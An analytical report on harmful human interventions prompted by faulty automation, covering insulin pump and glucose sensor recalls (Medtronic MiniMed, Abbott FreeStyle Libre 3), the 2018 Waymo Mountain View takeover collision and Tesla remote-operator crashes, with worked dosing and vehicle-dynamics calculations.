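|---|---|---|---|
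| 20% | 150 minutes | 1.5 U | 0.9 U |
| 40% | 120 minutes | 3 U | 1.5 U |
| 60% | 50 minutes | 4.5 U | 0.9 U |
| 70% | 70 minutes | 5.25 U | 1.5 U |
| 80% | 90 minutes | 6 U | 2.25 U |

The figures in the last column may be smaller than expected because the pump has counted the held-back insulin as delivered, so its calculator subtracts most of it from any correction. The count is wrong only because the pump has been reducing it over time, as if the insulin had already started to work.

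This makes an ordinary correction much safer than a phantom meal, although Maity and colleagues treat the two as different routes to the same dose. Suppose the person from the earlier example has the 80% blockage and sees a reading of 300 mg/dL just before it clears. Lowering glucose to 120 mg/dL takes nine units. The pump counts 4.7 units as active and suggests a correction of 4.3, but the right amount is about two. The pump can offset the surplus of 2.25 units by withholding background insulin for a little over an hour. If the user enters a phantom meal of 26 grams to get the full nine units, the surplus is about seven units. Offsetting that would take nearly four hours, and the pump could start later because its forecast includes the phantom food.

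The simulation is weaker evidence than the paper's wording suggests. Maity and colleagues write that the combination of a phantom meal and a faulty pump ends in "severe hypoglycemia", and one of their graphs shows a phantom meal pushing a faulty pump outside its safety limits. Yet their results section reports that all the glucose traces stayed above 70 mg/dL. These statements can both be true only if the second refers to runs without a phantom meal. Those runs would then show that glucose stays safe with the fault alone. But the paper doesn't give the size of the phantom meal or include a run with a phantom meal and a healthy cartridge, so the phantom meal might have caused the hypoglycemia by itself.

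The doses are also odd. The "typical" person in the exercise simulations needs one unit of insulin per 15 grams of carbohydrate, so a 20-gram meal needs about 1.3 units, not 7.5. The researchers also chose the range of blockages and delays themselves. Their follow-up, *Detection of Unknown Errors in Human-Centered Systems* (2024), explains that they used simulators because real data on such faults are scarce.

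### The MiniMed retainer-ring recall

Maity and colleagues say the cartridge fault occurred in Medtronic's 670G, citing a recall notice from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Medtronic started the recall in November 2019, and the FDA put it in Class I, the most serious category. A drop or a knock could break the ring that locks the insulin cartridge in place in MiniMed 600 series pumps. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall MiniMed 670G System with SmartGuard* (2020) lists the device's design as the cause.

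The real defect only partly resembled the simulated one. Both can leave a user with too little insulin and a high reading. Medtronic explains in a letter to customers, *URGENT MEDICAL DEVICE RECALL*, that a loose cartridge can leave a gap, so that the pump fails to push the expected insulin into the body. But a user could find this fault by inspecting the pump, because the ring was loose, damaged or missing, or the cartridge would not lock. Neither Medtronic nor the FDA describes a cartridge that holds insulin back for an hour or two and then releases it on its own.

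They do describe a sudden large dose, with a different trigger. If the ring has broken and the user pushes the cartridge back into the pump while the tubing is still attached to the body, the push can drive in a lot of insulin at once. The amount might even be close to what the person had missed. If the pump's piston kept advancing while the cartridge slid outwards, pushing the cartridge back would deliver roughly the skipped insulin, including any corrections and phantom meals from the hours in between. (That is an inference from the mechanism, and neither Medtronic nor the FDA goes into this detail.)

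Pushing the cartridge back in fits the definition of an out-of-context intervention better than anything in the simulation. The user sees a danger in the loose cartridge and perhaps in a high glucose reading. Pushing the cartridge in firmly is correct when the tubing is disconnected, but it can cause severe low blood sugar when the tubing is connected. Medtronic warns against this in its letter, but the company and the FDA give it as an example of what could happen and don't say how many people did it.

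The paper's injury figure is wrong. Maity and colleagues write of "1 death and 20,000 injuries", but the FDA's *Medtronic Recalls MiniMed Insulin Pumps for Incorrect Insulin Dosing* (2020) lists 26,421 complaints, 2,175 injuries and one death for 322,005 pumps recalled in the United States. The paper's figure is about nine times the FDA's and is much closer to the number of complaints, which includes reports of broken rings that hurt nobody.

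The ring may not have caused all 2,175 reported injuries. Medtronic (2021) said that a review with independent medical experts had not confirmed a direct link between damaged rings and the reported injuries and deaths. The company had an obvious interest in that finding, but the FDA also wrote in its revised *Medtronic Recalls MiniMed Insulin Pumps for Incorrect Insulin Dosing* that the events "may not have been directly related" to the rings. By then the recall covered 463,464 pumps, and Medtronic was replacing every pump that had the old clear ring, even if the ring was not broken.

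The number of complaints is also uncertain. The FDA's warning letter to the company, *Medtronic, Inc. MARCS-CMS 617539* (2021), reports more than 74,000 complaints about the rings between June 2016 and November 2019, nearly three times the figure in the agency's first notice. It doesn't explain the difference. The letter also describes two customers with glucose of 450 and 434 mg/dL whose pumps would not hold the cartridge. The simulation starts from the same kind of persistent high glucose. Both customers had the redesigned black ring that was supposed to fix the problem, and the letter mentions no low glucose afterwards for either of them. None of these documents records whether the injured users had taken extra insulin, so the recall doesn't show that the simulated sequence happened to anyone.

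A newer recall, from April 2026, may come closer to a hidden fault. It covers several generations of Medtronic pumps, including the 600 series, according to Consumer Recalls USA's *Medtronic MiniMed, Inc. Recalls*, which reproduces official recall entries. These pumps can deliver too little insulin when they are lower than the infusion site and too much when they are higher. A user who moves the pump from a belt to a shelf above the bed could therefore get too little insulin and then too much, even though no part is broken. The entry gives no amounts, so the effect may usually be small.

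### Out of context or misinformed

A user who takes a correction dose while a hidden fault holds back insulin meets the four conditions for an out-of-context intervention if the dose causes a low. The device's log is also misleading, because it lists insulin that never arrived. This second problem matters more for prevention. Telling the user to check the insulin on board would not be enough, because that number would be false, so the device would have to detect the fault.

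Boughton and colleagues advise users who suspect an infusion-set fault to inject insulin with a pen and fit a new set, which would help here too. Disconnecting and discarding the old cartridge as well prevents the trapped insulin from entering the body later. Users don't need to know whether the insulin is blocked permanently or only delayed, because these steps work in both cases.

The phantom meal is harder to excuse as the device's mistake, because the user has knowingly added a false record of food to the pump's wrong record of insulin. Many users probably enter the meal to get a bigger dose, without knowing that it also stops the pump from subtracting insulin on board and may delay its response to a low. A clinician could explain both effects in a few minutes.

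In the real retainer ring case, whether users had been warned depends on the date. From November 2019, Medtronic told customers to examine the ring and to stop using the pump if it was damaged. Someone who ignored a loose cartridge after that and kept taking corrections had been warned. Earlier users had no such warning, although Medtronic had opened an investigation into the rings in June 2016. According to the FDA's warning letter, the company planned to write to customers that year but decided against it, for a reason redacted in the published letter. Medtronic's assessment had rated serious harm as "improbable", and the FDA found that the formula behind this rating underestimated the risk.

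## Eating or skipping insulin because of a low glucose reading

When the glucose reading is low, users eat sugar and may skip or delay their next dose of insulin. Both are sensible when glucose really is low, though people on automated pumps often need less sugar than they have learned to take. If the sensor is wrong and glucose is already high, both push it higher.

### How much sugar a real low needs

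The usual rule for a mild low is to take 15 grams of fast-acting carbohydrate, wait 15 minutes and check again. It predates automated pumps and suits people whose background insulin keeps acting regardless of their glucose level, such as those who inject long-acting insulin once a day. An automated pump has often delivered no insulin for some time before glucose gets low, so Boughton and colleagues advise that about 4 grams can sometimes be enough to prevent a low or treat a mild one (54 to 70 mg/dL).

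By the rules of thumb from the earlier correction example, a pump delivers about 1/48 of the daily total as background insulin each hour, and one unit covers 500 / total grams of carbohydrate. An hour without background insulin is therefore worth

(total / 48) × (500 / total) = 500 / 48, or about 10 grams of carbohydrate

The total daily insulin dose cancels out, so the answer is the same for someone who takes 90 units a day as for someone who takes 46. If the pump stopped delivering insulin an hour ago, a person who would otherwise need 15 grams of carbohydrate needs only about 5.

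Suppose glucose is 65 mg/dL, the pump stopped delivering insulin an hour ago, and no surplus insulin remains from earlier doses. By the same rules, each gram of carbohydrate raises glucose by 3.6 mg/dL, and the missing insulin adds about 38 mg/dL over the next few hours. Eating 4 grams would then bring glucose to about 117 mg/dL, 15 grams to about 157, and 40 grams (roughly a large glass of juice and a couple of biscuits) to nearly 250.

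In practice the pump would resume insulin as glucose rose, so the peak would be lower. But that insulin acts late and can cause another low. Boughton and colleagues warn against a large snack before exercise for this reason, and recommend small amounts of carbohydrate before and during exercise instead.

Four grams is too little when a lot of insulin is still acting. The person who took nine unneeded units in the earlier example was on course to fall to about 53 mg/dL after three hours without background insulin, and would need about 19 grams to get back to 120. Users therefore have to check what the pump has recently delivered before deciding how much to eat, just as they do before a correction.

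Evidence for eating smaller amounts of carbohydrate is limited. Boughton and colleagues cite no trial that compared 4 grams with 15. In *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital*, Avari, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) suggest a snack of 4 to 8 grams when a patient's glucose is between 72 and 108 mg/dL and falling. But they also tell hospitals to switch automated pumps to manual control in most cases, so a small snack is enough there mainly because the patient eats it early. They acknowledge that many of their recommendations on sensors are based on expert opinion and small studies.

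None of this applies to a severe low, which Urakami (2023) defines in *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia* as one that impairs thinking so badly that the person needs someone else's help. A severe low can cause convulsions, coma or death. Anyone below 54 mg/dL should take the full amount of sugar at once, and someone who can't swallow safely needs glucagon and an ambulance.

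### Fear of lows

Severe lows have become much rarer. Urakami cites a rate of 61 per 100 patients a year under intensive insulin treatment in a large trial reported in 1997, and rates below 6 in recent studies of children and teenagers. Families still fear severe lows, especially at night, and lose sleep as a result. There is some reason for the fear, because the hormonal response to a low is weaker during sleep and people are less likely to wake. In studies that tracked glucose overnight, patients and their families missed almost half of the lows. Urakami adds that the fear can be useful because it keeps people watchful.

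A low reading can also make people eat too much. A frightened person is likely to keep eating until the reading recovers, but the sensor can run as much as 15 minutes behind a finger-prick test, according to WTOP's *What you should know about wearable glucose monitors in wake of recall* (2026). Avari and colleagues tell hospital staff to use finger-pricks both to confirm a low and to track the recovery.

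Someone who overshoots may then correct the high and start the cycle of corrections and rescues described earlier. When the low is real, though, eating too much sugar is usually safer than eating too little.

### Falsely low readings from the FreeStyle Libre 3

Eating extra sugar is no longer the safer mistake if the low reading is false. Abbott (2025) announced in November that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could show glucose as lower than it was. The company traced the problem to one production line, which had made about 3 million sensors for the US market, and estimated that about half of those had already been used or had expired.

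The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* warns that false low readings over a long period may lead people to eat too much carbohydrate or to skip or delay insulin, which could injure or kill them. When Abbott made its announcement, it had received reports of 736 severe events worldwide, including 57 in the United States, and seven deaths, all in other countries. By 7 January 2026, the count had risen to 860 serious injuries, while the number of deaths remained at seven. In February, the FDA classified the recall as Class I.

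These numbers are weak evidence about cause. Abbott calls the events "potentially associated" with the fault, and people with diabetes can become seriously ill while wearing a bad sensor for unrelated reasons. Neither Abbott nor the FDA says what the injured people did. Some may have eaten sugar or skipped insulin, while others may have done nothing because the display hid a high that needed treatment. Only those who ate or skipped insulin could have made an out-of-context intervention. WHIO's *Deadly consequences of faulty monitors*, a local television report, attributes the seven deaths to people eating to raise their glucose readings, a claim the FDA's notice does not make.

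The counts also don't give a rate of harm, because the 736 events are worldwide while the 3 million sensors are American. The US figures alone give 57 events for at most about 1.5 million sensors worn, or roughly one in 26,000. But many injuries probably go unreported, and not every sensor from the line was faulty. The count may have risen by January partly because people who heard about the fault reported earlier injuries.

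### The death of Michael Ford

Medical Brief's *Recalled glucose monitor linked to seven deaths*, a summary of an NBC News investigation, describes the case of Michael Ford, a 68-year-old Californian with type 2 diabetes whose son Davonte was his full-time carer. One morning in November 2025, a low-glucose alert woke them both. Doctors had told Davonte to treat a low with fast-acting carbohydrate, so he gave his father coffee with two spoons of sugar. When that barely changed the reading, he brought a second cup, then sweetened tea and a biscuit, but the reading stayed around 68 mg/dL.

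Then Michael's speech slowed and his eyelids grew heavy. Davonte called an ambulance, and the paramedics measured his father's glucose at 551 mg/dL. Michael died in intensive care the next day after several cardiac arrests, a week before Abbott's announcement.

Davonte has sued Abbott. According to McCune Law Group, which filed the suit, the complaint alleges that the sugar raised an already critical glucose level and led to the cardiac arrests. It also alleges that Abbott knew about the defect and failed to disclose it in time. These claims are unproven, and Abbott had not yet responded in court when NBC News reported the case.

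The case clearly meets three of the four conditions for an out-of-context intervention. Davonte perceived a danger, doctors recommend sugar for low glucose, and his father's glucose wasn't low. How much harm the sugar did is less clear. The drinks and the biscuit probably contained about 35 grams of carbohydrate, which by the earlier rule of thumb would raise glucose by about 126 mg/dL. This estimate is rough because the rule is meant for type 1 diabetes and nobody measured the sugar. The real effect could have been twice as large, but Michael's glucose was already around 300 before the first cup. The false reading may therefore have done as much harm by delaying the ambulance as by prompting Davonte to give him sugar.

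Abbott's count of deaths doesn't include Michael Ford. His sensor came from one of the recalled lots, but Abbott had not listed its serial number. An Abbott spokesperson told NBC News that the problem did not affect every sensor in a lot. So even if the warning had come earlier and Davonte had looked up the number, Abbott's website would not have identified the sensor as faulty.

### Whether a user could have known

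Abbott told users to do a finger-prick test whenever the sensor's reading didn't match their symptoms or expectations. But the FDA describes these sensors as replacing such tests for most treatment decisions, so users need some reason to suspect a particular reading before they check it.

Symptoms sometimes give a reason to doubt a low reading. Someone who usually feels shaky at 60 mg/dL should be suspicious of that number if they feel fine. But Urakami reports that about a quarter of adults with type 1 diabetes have impaired awareness of lows, and those people can't rule out a low because they feel fine. Someone just woken by an alarm may not be able to judge their symptoms either. Symptoms can also seem to confirm a false low reading, because very high glucose can make people drowsy and confused too. Michael Ford's slow speech would have been consistent with a worsening low.

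The better clue for Davonte Ford was that his father didn't respond to the sugar. If his father's glucose had really been low, two sweetened coffees should have raised it noticeably. But a carer who sees no improvement could easily conclude that the patient needs more sugar, and the advice to test when readings don't match "expectations" leaves out what to expect.

A stricter rule, to confirm every low sensor reading with a finger-prick, would also protect people without symptoms. Vandhna Sharma, an endocrinologist interviewed by WTOP, recommends this, and Avari and colleagues give the same advice for hospital patients. But looking for the meter could delay treatment of a real low. A reasonable compromise is to treat first if the meter isn't within reach, and to test before giving any more sugar. A single 15-gram helping does little harm if glucose was normal all along.

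Users can always test their blood glucose before deciding to skip insulin, however. Skipping it by mistake is most dangerous in type 1 diabetes, where a lack of insulin can lead to ketoacidosis within hours.

False lows can also change how people respond to later alarms. Angela Ivery, a 71-year-old Libre 3 user, went to an emergency room several times after low alerts, but the hospital found that her glucose was normal. She now relies on finger-pricks but told NBC News that she still worries about her sugar dropping when she goes out. Other users may start to ignore their alarms and then miss a real low, as drivers can start to ignore warnings after repeated false alarms.

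### When the same sensor steers a pump

An automated pump can hide a faulty sensor. Cathy Bennett, another user in the Medical Brief article, saw readings in the 60s when finger-pricks showed 170 to 190 mg/dL. Suppose a pump relies on a sensor that always reads 110 mg/dL too low. The display shows 65 when the true level is 175, so the pump stops insulin and the user eats 15 grams of carbohydrate. True glucose rises to about 229, but the display shows a normal reading of 119.

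The treatment appears to have worked. From then on, the algorithm keeps the displayed glucose near its target of 120, so true glucose stays near 230. Someone who injected their insulin would keep seeing lows and might begin to doubt the sensor, but the pump has adjusted the insulin until the readings look normal. The user's own doses will also be too small. With a correction factor of 20, the dose formula gives 5.5 units too few each time.

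A falsely high reading becomes dangerous at a much smaller error than a falsely low one. If the sensor read 50 mg/dL too high, a pump with a target of 120 would bring true glucose to 70, the edge of hypoglycaemia. In 2024, Abbott recalled some Libre 3 sensors for falsely high readings, and the FDA listed two injuries and no deaths.

If the reading stays low whatever the user does, as Michael Ford's did, the pump keeps withholding insulin. For the person in the worked example, each hour of this raises glucose by about 38 mg/dL. Some pumps limit how long they withhold insulin. Urakami describes older models that suspend background insulin for up to two hours after detecting a low and then resume it at the normal rate. Boughton and colleagues list a limit of 2.5 hours at minimum delivery for the 670G and three to six hours for the 780G, but no limit for CamAPS FX or Control-IQ. Such a limit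 protects someone whose low reading is false, but it can also restart insulin during a real low that nobody has noticed.

If the user skips a meal dose during the same period, the body may get almost no insulin. A ketone measurement could reveal the lack of insulin even while the glucose reading looks low. In August 2026, Abbott (2026) announced FDA authorisation for a sensor that measures both glucose and ketones. Abbott designed it to work with automated pumps and planned to launch it in the United States later that year. The sensor would help with a false low only if the fault did not also affect the ketone measurement.

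Neither Abbott nor the FDA says how many of the people injured in the Libre 3 case used automated pumps. Tandem recalled some of its Mobi pumps for a different fault, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). The pumps could detect blockages that didn't exist and suspend insulin delivery until the user responded to the alarm. By late October 2026, the company had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem. Mobi users at least get an alarm when their insulin stops, whereas the alarm during a false low prompts users to eat.

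## The 2018 Waymo collision and what would have happened without the takeover

On 19 October 2018, a safety driver for Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google, changed lanes in Mountain View, California, to avoid a car and hit a motorcyclist, who was injured. The collision closely resembles the hypothetical swerve away from a drifting truck. Someone who regrets a correction dose of insulin usually has time to eat before it takes full effect, but a driver who swerves the wrong way has no comparable chance to correct the mistake.

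### The collision on El Camino Real

California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report any collision that causes damage, injury or death (California DMV, 2026). According to Waymo's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018), a Chrysler Pacifica minivan was driving itself west along El Camino Real at about 21 mph, at 7:16 a.m. in clear weather. A box truck was blocking two lanes, and a car in the lane to the van's left began moving into the van's lane to get around the truck.

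The test driver switched off the self-driving mode and began to change into the lane on the right. A motorcyclist travelling at about 28 mph had just moved from behind the van into that lane to overtake. The motorcycle and the van collided at the van's right rear corner. The van had minor bumper damage. The motorcyclist reported injuries and went to hospital. The report doesn't describe the injuries.

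At those speeds, the motorcycle was gaining about 10 feet on the van every second, so two seconds before contact it was about 20 feet behind the bumper and may still have been in the van's lane. A driver who checked the right-hand mirror at that moment could have seen an empty lane. Waymo acknowledged that its driver did not see the motorcyclist, but did not say whether he looked.

Waymo gave two slightly different accounts of the danger. It wrote in the collision report that the driver acted "out of an abundance of caution". Its chief executive wrote in *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) that the other car moved "abruptly" towards the van's lane, and that the driver reacted to what he thought would be a collision. The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Spins Tragedy Into Triumph for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) called the evasive action "a little curious" at such a low speed, unless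 the car was merging directly into the van. How close the other car came matters a lot for judging what would have happened if the driver had done nothing.

### How Waymo replayed the takeover

Waymo claimed that its software would have avoided the collision. The driver was watching the car, but the system was tracking both the car and the motorcyclist and had correctly predicted what each would do. In the company's simulation, the van slowed, shifted slightly within its lane and hit nobody.

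The statement doesn't explain how the simulation worked. Two years later, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, described how the company replays takeovers, and it probably used something similar in 2018. The method has four steps:

1. The simulator starts with the vehicle's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. It runs the driving software on the recorded sensor data to work out where the vehicle would have gone.
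2. It compares this path with the recorded movements of everyone else. If the vehicle never overlaps with another road user, the replay ends without contact.
3. If there is an overlap, a model of human collision avoidance replaces the other person's recorded movements. The model determines how soon that person would have reacted and how they would have braked or swerved.
4. If there is still contact, analysts estimate its severity from the speed and angle of impact and from what the vehicle hit.

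The third step is necessary because other people react to the vehicle. Schwall and colleagues describe a vehicle that starts to slow for a pedestrian on the pavement. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and resumes the original speed, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. If a replay without the takeover slows the vehicle but leaves the car behind on its recorded path, the two collide, although the driver behind would probably have slowed too.

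The Mountain View collision raises the same problem. The van was leaving its lane, which made room for the merging car, so movements recorded after the takeover can't show what the other driver would have done if the van had stayed. The driver might have noticed the van and moved back, or might have kept coming. Schwall and colleagues used models that always respond the same way to the same situation, and they acknowledge that a distracted driver could turn a simulated miss into a real collision. A driver who reacted better than the model might also have avoided a simulated collision.

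Waymo's claim is still plausible, because the van was moving slowly and the merging car was ahead of it. If the van had braked at 10 feet per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop, then after two seconds it would have dropped back 20 feet, more than the length of most cars, relative to a car holding a steady 21 mph. Slowing would also have let the motorcyclist pass sooner. The sideways shift is harder to assess, because Waymo gives neither its direction nor its size, and a shift away from the merging car would have taken the van closer to the motorcycle.

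A human driver can also take over and slow down in the same lane, but Waymo compared its software only with a driver who swerved. The replay is therefore better evidence that braking was the right response than that the software was the better driver.

Nobody outside Waymo could check the replay from the company's statement, which gives no distances, video or software version. Waymo wrote the driving software, collected the data and built the simulator, and it had an interest in the result. The statement also presents the collision as a type of accident that self-driving vehicles can prevent, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one simulation.

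To its credit, Waymo later published replays that were less favourable to its software. In four of those in Schwall and colleagues' paper, another vehicle tried to pass a Waymo vehicle on the right while it was slowing for a right turn with its indicator on. The operators took over and avoided contact, but in simulation the software turned and the vehicles collided. These cases weaken one argument for the Mountain View claim, that the system sees in every direction at all times, because a vehicle can detect someone passing on its right and still turn across their path. They don't disprove the claim itself, since the van in Mountain View was going straight on.

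### Whether the lane change was out of context

The takeover meets the first condition for an out-of-context intervention because the driver saw a danger and acted on it. It also meets the third, because a lane change is safe only if the lane is free, and a motorcyclist had just entered it.

The second condition, support from competent advice, is harder to check. Waymo said its test drivers took defensive driving courses and received guidance on fast-moving situations, but neither the statement nor the collision report quotes the instructions that applied that morning. Schwall and colleagues describe the operator's job in 2019 as watching the automation and being ready to take control in a safety-related conflict, and they say cautious takeovers reduce the risk of collisions. If the rules were similar in 2018, the driver was doing what his employer wanted when he took control. He also had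 a recent example of the opposite mistake. Seven months earlier, an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its safety driver failed to intervene in time.

However, the lane change caused the harm, rather than the act of taking control. The support for changing lanes comes from the general advice to steer around an obstacle when there is room, which Waymo's courses presumably also taught.

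The causal condition involves two comparisons, and only the second needs a simulation. The van hit the motorcyclist because it moved towards his lane. If it had stayed where it was, he would almost certainly have ridden past. It is harder to determine whether the merging car would then have hit the van.

Even if it had, the outcome would probably have been better. The most likely alternative was a low-speed sideswipe between two cars travelling in the same direction. Schwall and colleagues list eight such contacts, one real and seven simulated, in which another vehicle changed lanes into a Waymo vehicle, and they classify all eight as events where no injury is expected. A sideswipe could have pushed the van towards the motorcycle, but at 21 mph it would probably not have moved it far. So the lane change counts as an out-of-context intervention even if Waymo's replay was wrong about the merging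 car.

That makes the Mountain View collision a clearer case than any of the real insulin cases, where it was hard to establish either what the user did or how much harm it caused. But a single collision is little evidence of how often safety drivers make this mistake.

### What thousands of replayed takeovers show

Schwall and colleagues counted every contact, however slight, over 6.1 million miles of automated driving with trained operators around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019. They also included 65,000 miles with nobody behind the wheel. They replayed the takeovers using the software each vehicle was running at the time, so the results apply to Waymo's 2019 vehicles, not its current robotaxis.

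The vehicles had 20 actual contacts. In another 27 cases, the operator took over and there was no contact, but a simulation without the takeover ended in one. Two of the actual contacts followed takeovers and would have been moderately worse without them, so the paper counts those two as simulated, for published totals of 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

A takeover can turn out in four ways:

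| After the takeover | In the replay without it | Effect of the takeover | Cases in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | Contact | Prevented a contact | 27 |
| Contact | Worse contact | Made it milder | 2 |
| No contact | No contact | Made no difference to safety | More than 99.9% of takeovers |
| Contact | No contact | Caused a contact | Not counted separately |

If Waymo's replay was right, the Mountain View collision belongs in the last row. None of the 18 actual contacts, as described, resembles it. In all of them, another road user ran into the Waymo vehicle, usually from behind. An operator's braking could have contributed to some of the rear-end collisions, but the paper doesn't say whether any followed a takeover.

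The 99.9% figure covers every occasion on which the automated mode ended, for any reason, and only a tiny fraction of those had to do with safety, so it doesn't show that operators were nearly always wrong to step in. The paper doesn't give the total. If 29 contacts are less than 0.1% of the total, operators must have ended automated driving more than 29,000 times, or more often than once every 210 miles on average. Most of these takeovers were probably routine. Among the takeovers that operators made because they saw a danger, the share that were needless is unknown.

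Takeovers can prevent more collisions than they cause even if a high share of them are needless. Suppose operators take over 1,000 times because they see a danger, and 970 of those takeovers are needless. A needless takeover usually causes only some braking, because nobody is close behind or in the next lane. If one needless takeover in 500 leads to a collision, the operators cause about two collisions and prevent up to 30.

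Operators can also prevent collisions that are worse than the ones they cause. Five of the simulated contacts were severe enough to set off an airbag. In one, a car came towards the Waymo vehicle on the wrong side of the road late at night. The software would have braked to a stop in its lane, which was the better choice in Mountain View, but here the other car would have hit it head-on at 29 mph.

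These results may not carry over to ordinary drivers. Waymo selected its operators for good driving records, trained them and monitored them for drowsiness. Their only task was to watch the road and the automation. Schwall and colleagues expected them to avoid collisions better than a person in a normal driving role.

### Finding takeovers in crash reports

A crash database doesn't necessarily show that a person had just taken over. Waymo accurately reported the Mountain View collision under "conventional mode", which California DMV draft rules define as a person in the driver's seat driving with the automated system off. The same category would include a collision in which an employee had been driving by hand all morning.

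The crash reported in ABC7 Chicago's *New van-like Waymo vehicle driven by human slams into parked cars* seems to be of that second kind. Waymo said one of its specialists was driving a new robotaxi model manually in Los Angeles when it left the road and hit several parked cars. The company didn't indicate that the specialist was reacting to anything the software had done, so this looks like an ordinary driving error.

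Tesla's reports have the opposite problem. When remote operators crashed its robotaxis, the company told the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that the automated system was engaged. The report on a January 2026 crash, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), lists the system as "verified engaged" and the driver type as "None". Only the written narrative shows that a remote operator was driving. Someone who sorted crashes by mode alone would count the Mountain View crash as human driving and the Tesla crash as automated driving, although a human had taken over in both.

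Until May 2026, Tesla also withheld the narratives as confidential business information. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* summarises the first set, which includes two crashes under remote control. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports a third, and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* describes two more.

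| Date and place | Situation before the operator drove | What the car hit | Speed | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car would not move forward | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph | Minor injury |
| January 2026, Austin | The safety monitor in the car asked for help with navigation, and the car had stopped | A construction barricade | 9 mph | Damage only |
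| May 2026, Houston | The car had stopped on a dead-end road | A tree stump hidden on a grassy slope | 2 mph | Damage only |
| August 2026, Dallas | The car had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV | The SUV | 0.4 mph | Damage only |
| August 2026, Austin | Not stated | A dumpster in an alley | 1 mph | Damage only |

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company, reports that the total had reached 43 robotaxi crashes by late November 2026, with the number under remote control still at five.

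### Remote operators who move a stuck car

Working out what would have happened without these interventions is much easier than in Mountain View, because it doesn't require simulating other drivers. In at least four of the five cases the car was stationary or stuck, so it would not have driven into a fence if no one had intervened.

But none of the narratives describes a danger that the operator was trying to avoid. The cars were stuck, and somebody had to move them. So the crashes don't meet the first condition and aren't strictly out-of-context interventions, even though a human took over from automation and caused the damage. They are closer to interventions prompted by inefficiency.

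Leaving the car at the end of the residential dead-end road for an employee to collect would have taken longer but avoided the tree stump. A stopped car can still be hit. In six of Tesla's first 17 reported crashes, another road user hit a stationary robotaxi. But those cars were waiting in traffic or at junctions, where they were much more exposed than a car at the end of a dead-end road.

Electrek blames the difficulty of remote driving, because the operator has a delayed and limited view and can't feel how the car is moving. Tesla hasn't published its system's lag, but if it were half a second, for illustration, a car would travel about 6.6 feet at 9 mph before the operator saw where it had been, compared with about 1.5 feet at 2 mph. This suggests that delay could have contributed to the barricade crash, while a poor view of the ground seems a more likely explanation for the incident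 with the hidden stump.

Electrek observes that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, but crash reports leave out the interventions that went well, so they don't show that remote driving usually goes wrong. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its remote operators drive. Five crashes would be alarming in 50 interventions but might be acceptable in 50,000 at walking pace.

In a February 2026 letter to Senator Ed Markey, quoted by Electrek, Waymo said that its remote staff don't drive its cars but give guidance, which the software can accept or reject. Motorhead found no remote driving in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company. Waymo's stated policy makes that result expected for its cars, but the result doesn't show that the guidance is always good. If the software hit an obstacle because it followed bad guidance, the crash report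 could still accurately list the software as the driver.

Waymo's one exception is that a specially trained employee can prompt a stuck vehicle to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, to get it out of a traffic lane. The company said it had never used this function outside training. A 2 mph limit would have made Tesla's fence and barricade crashes milder, but the other three crashes happened at or below that speed.

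## Experiments on drivers who take over from partial automation

In a simulator, researchers can put dozens of drivers into the same emergency and compare what they do, which is impossible with a real crash like the Mountain View collision. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) mentions a 2019 review of 129 studies on how long drivers take to resume control. Response time is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to whether the driver did the right thing.

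### What a driver has to do

A driver who takes over has to look at the road, work out what is happening, choose between braking and steering, and keep the car stable while doing it. Skipping a step saves time, so a shorter reaction time can come from a worse decision. For example, a driver who swerves without checking the mirror starts to steer sooner than one who checks.

Braking and steering also require different knowledge. To brake in their lane, drivers mainly need to know how close the vehicle behind is. To change lanes, they need to check their mirrors and look over their shoulder for vehicles beside them or coming up fast in the next lane. A driver who looks up from a screen sees the hazard ahead first and may act before checking the surrounding traffic. Braking is also easier to reverse, because a driver can release the pedal after half a second if the danger passes, while a half-finished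 lane change leaves the car across two lanes.

### How a swerve becomes an overcorrection

The same turn of the steering wheel pushes a car sideways much harder at high speed. If tyres didn't slip, the sideways acceleration would be

a = v² × δ / L

where v is the speed, δ is the angle of the front wheels in radians, and L is the distance between the axles. Consider a car with axles 2.9 metres apart, whose front wheels turn by 1 degree for every 15 degrees at the steering wheel. Turning the steering wheel by 15 degrees gives 1.2 m/s² at 50 km/h and 4.6 m/s² at 100 km/h. Real tyres slip a little, which softens the response at speed, but it is still much sharper than in town.

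To change lanes, a driver steers one way until the car is halfway across, then steers back to stop the sideways movement. The table shows what happens at each speed if the driver steers back 0.3 seconds late, the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the tyres don't slip.

| | 50 km/h | 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the halfway point | 1.7 s | 0.9 s |
| Sideways speed when the driver steers back | 2.4 m/s | 5.4 m/s |
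| Distance left to the middle of the new lane | 1.1 m | 0.3 m |
| Sideways acceleration needed to stop there | 2.6 m/s² | More than 40 m/s² |

Dry tyres can provide roughly 8 or 9 m/s² of sideways acceleration, so the driver can easily recover at 50 km/h. At 100 km/h, the driver cannot keep the car from overshooting the middle of the lane. Even if they steer back at 8 m/s², the car ends up 1.5 metres past the middle, with more than half a metre of it over the next lane line. They then have to steer in the original direction, with the tyres already near their limit.

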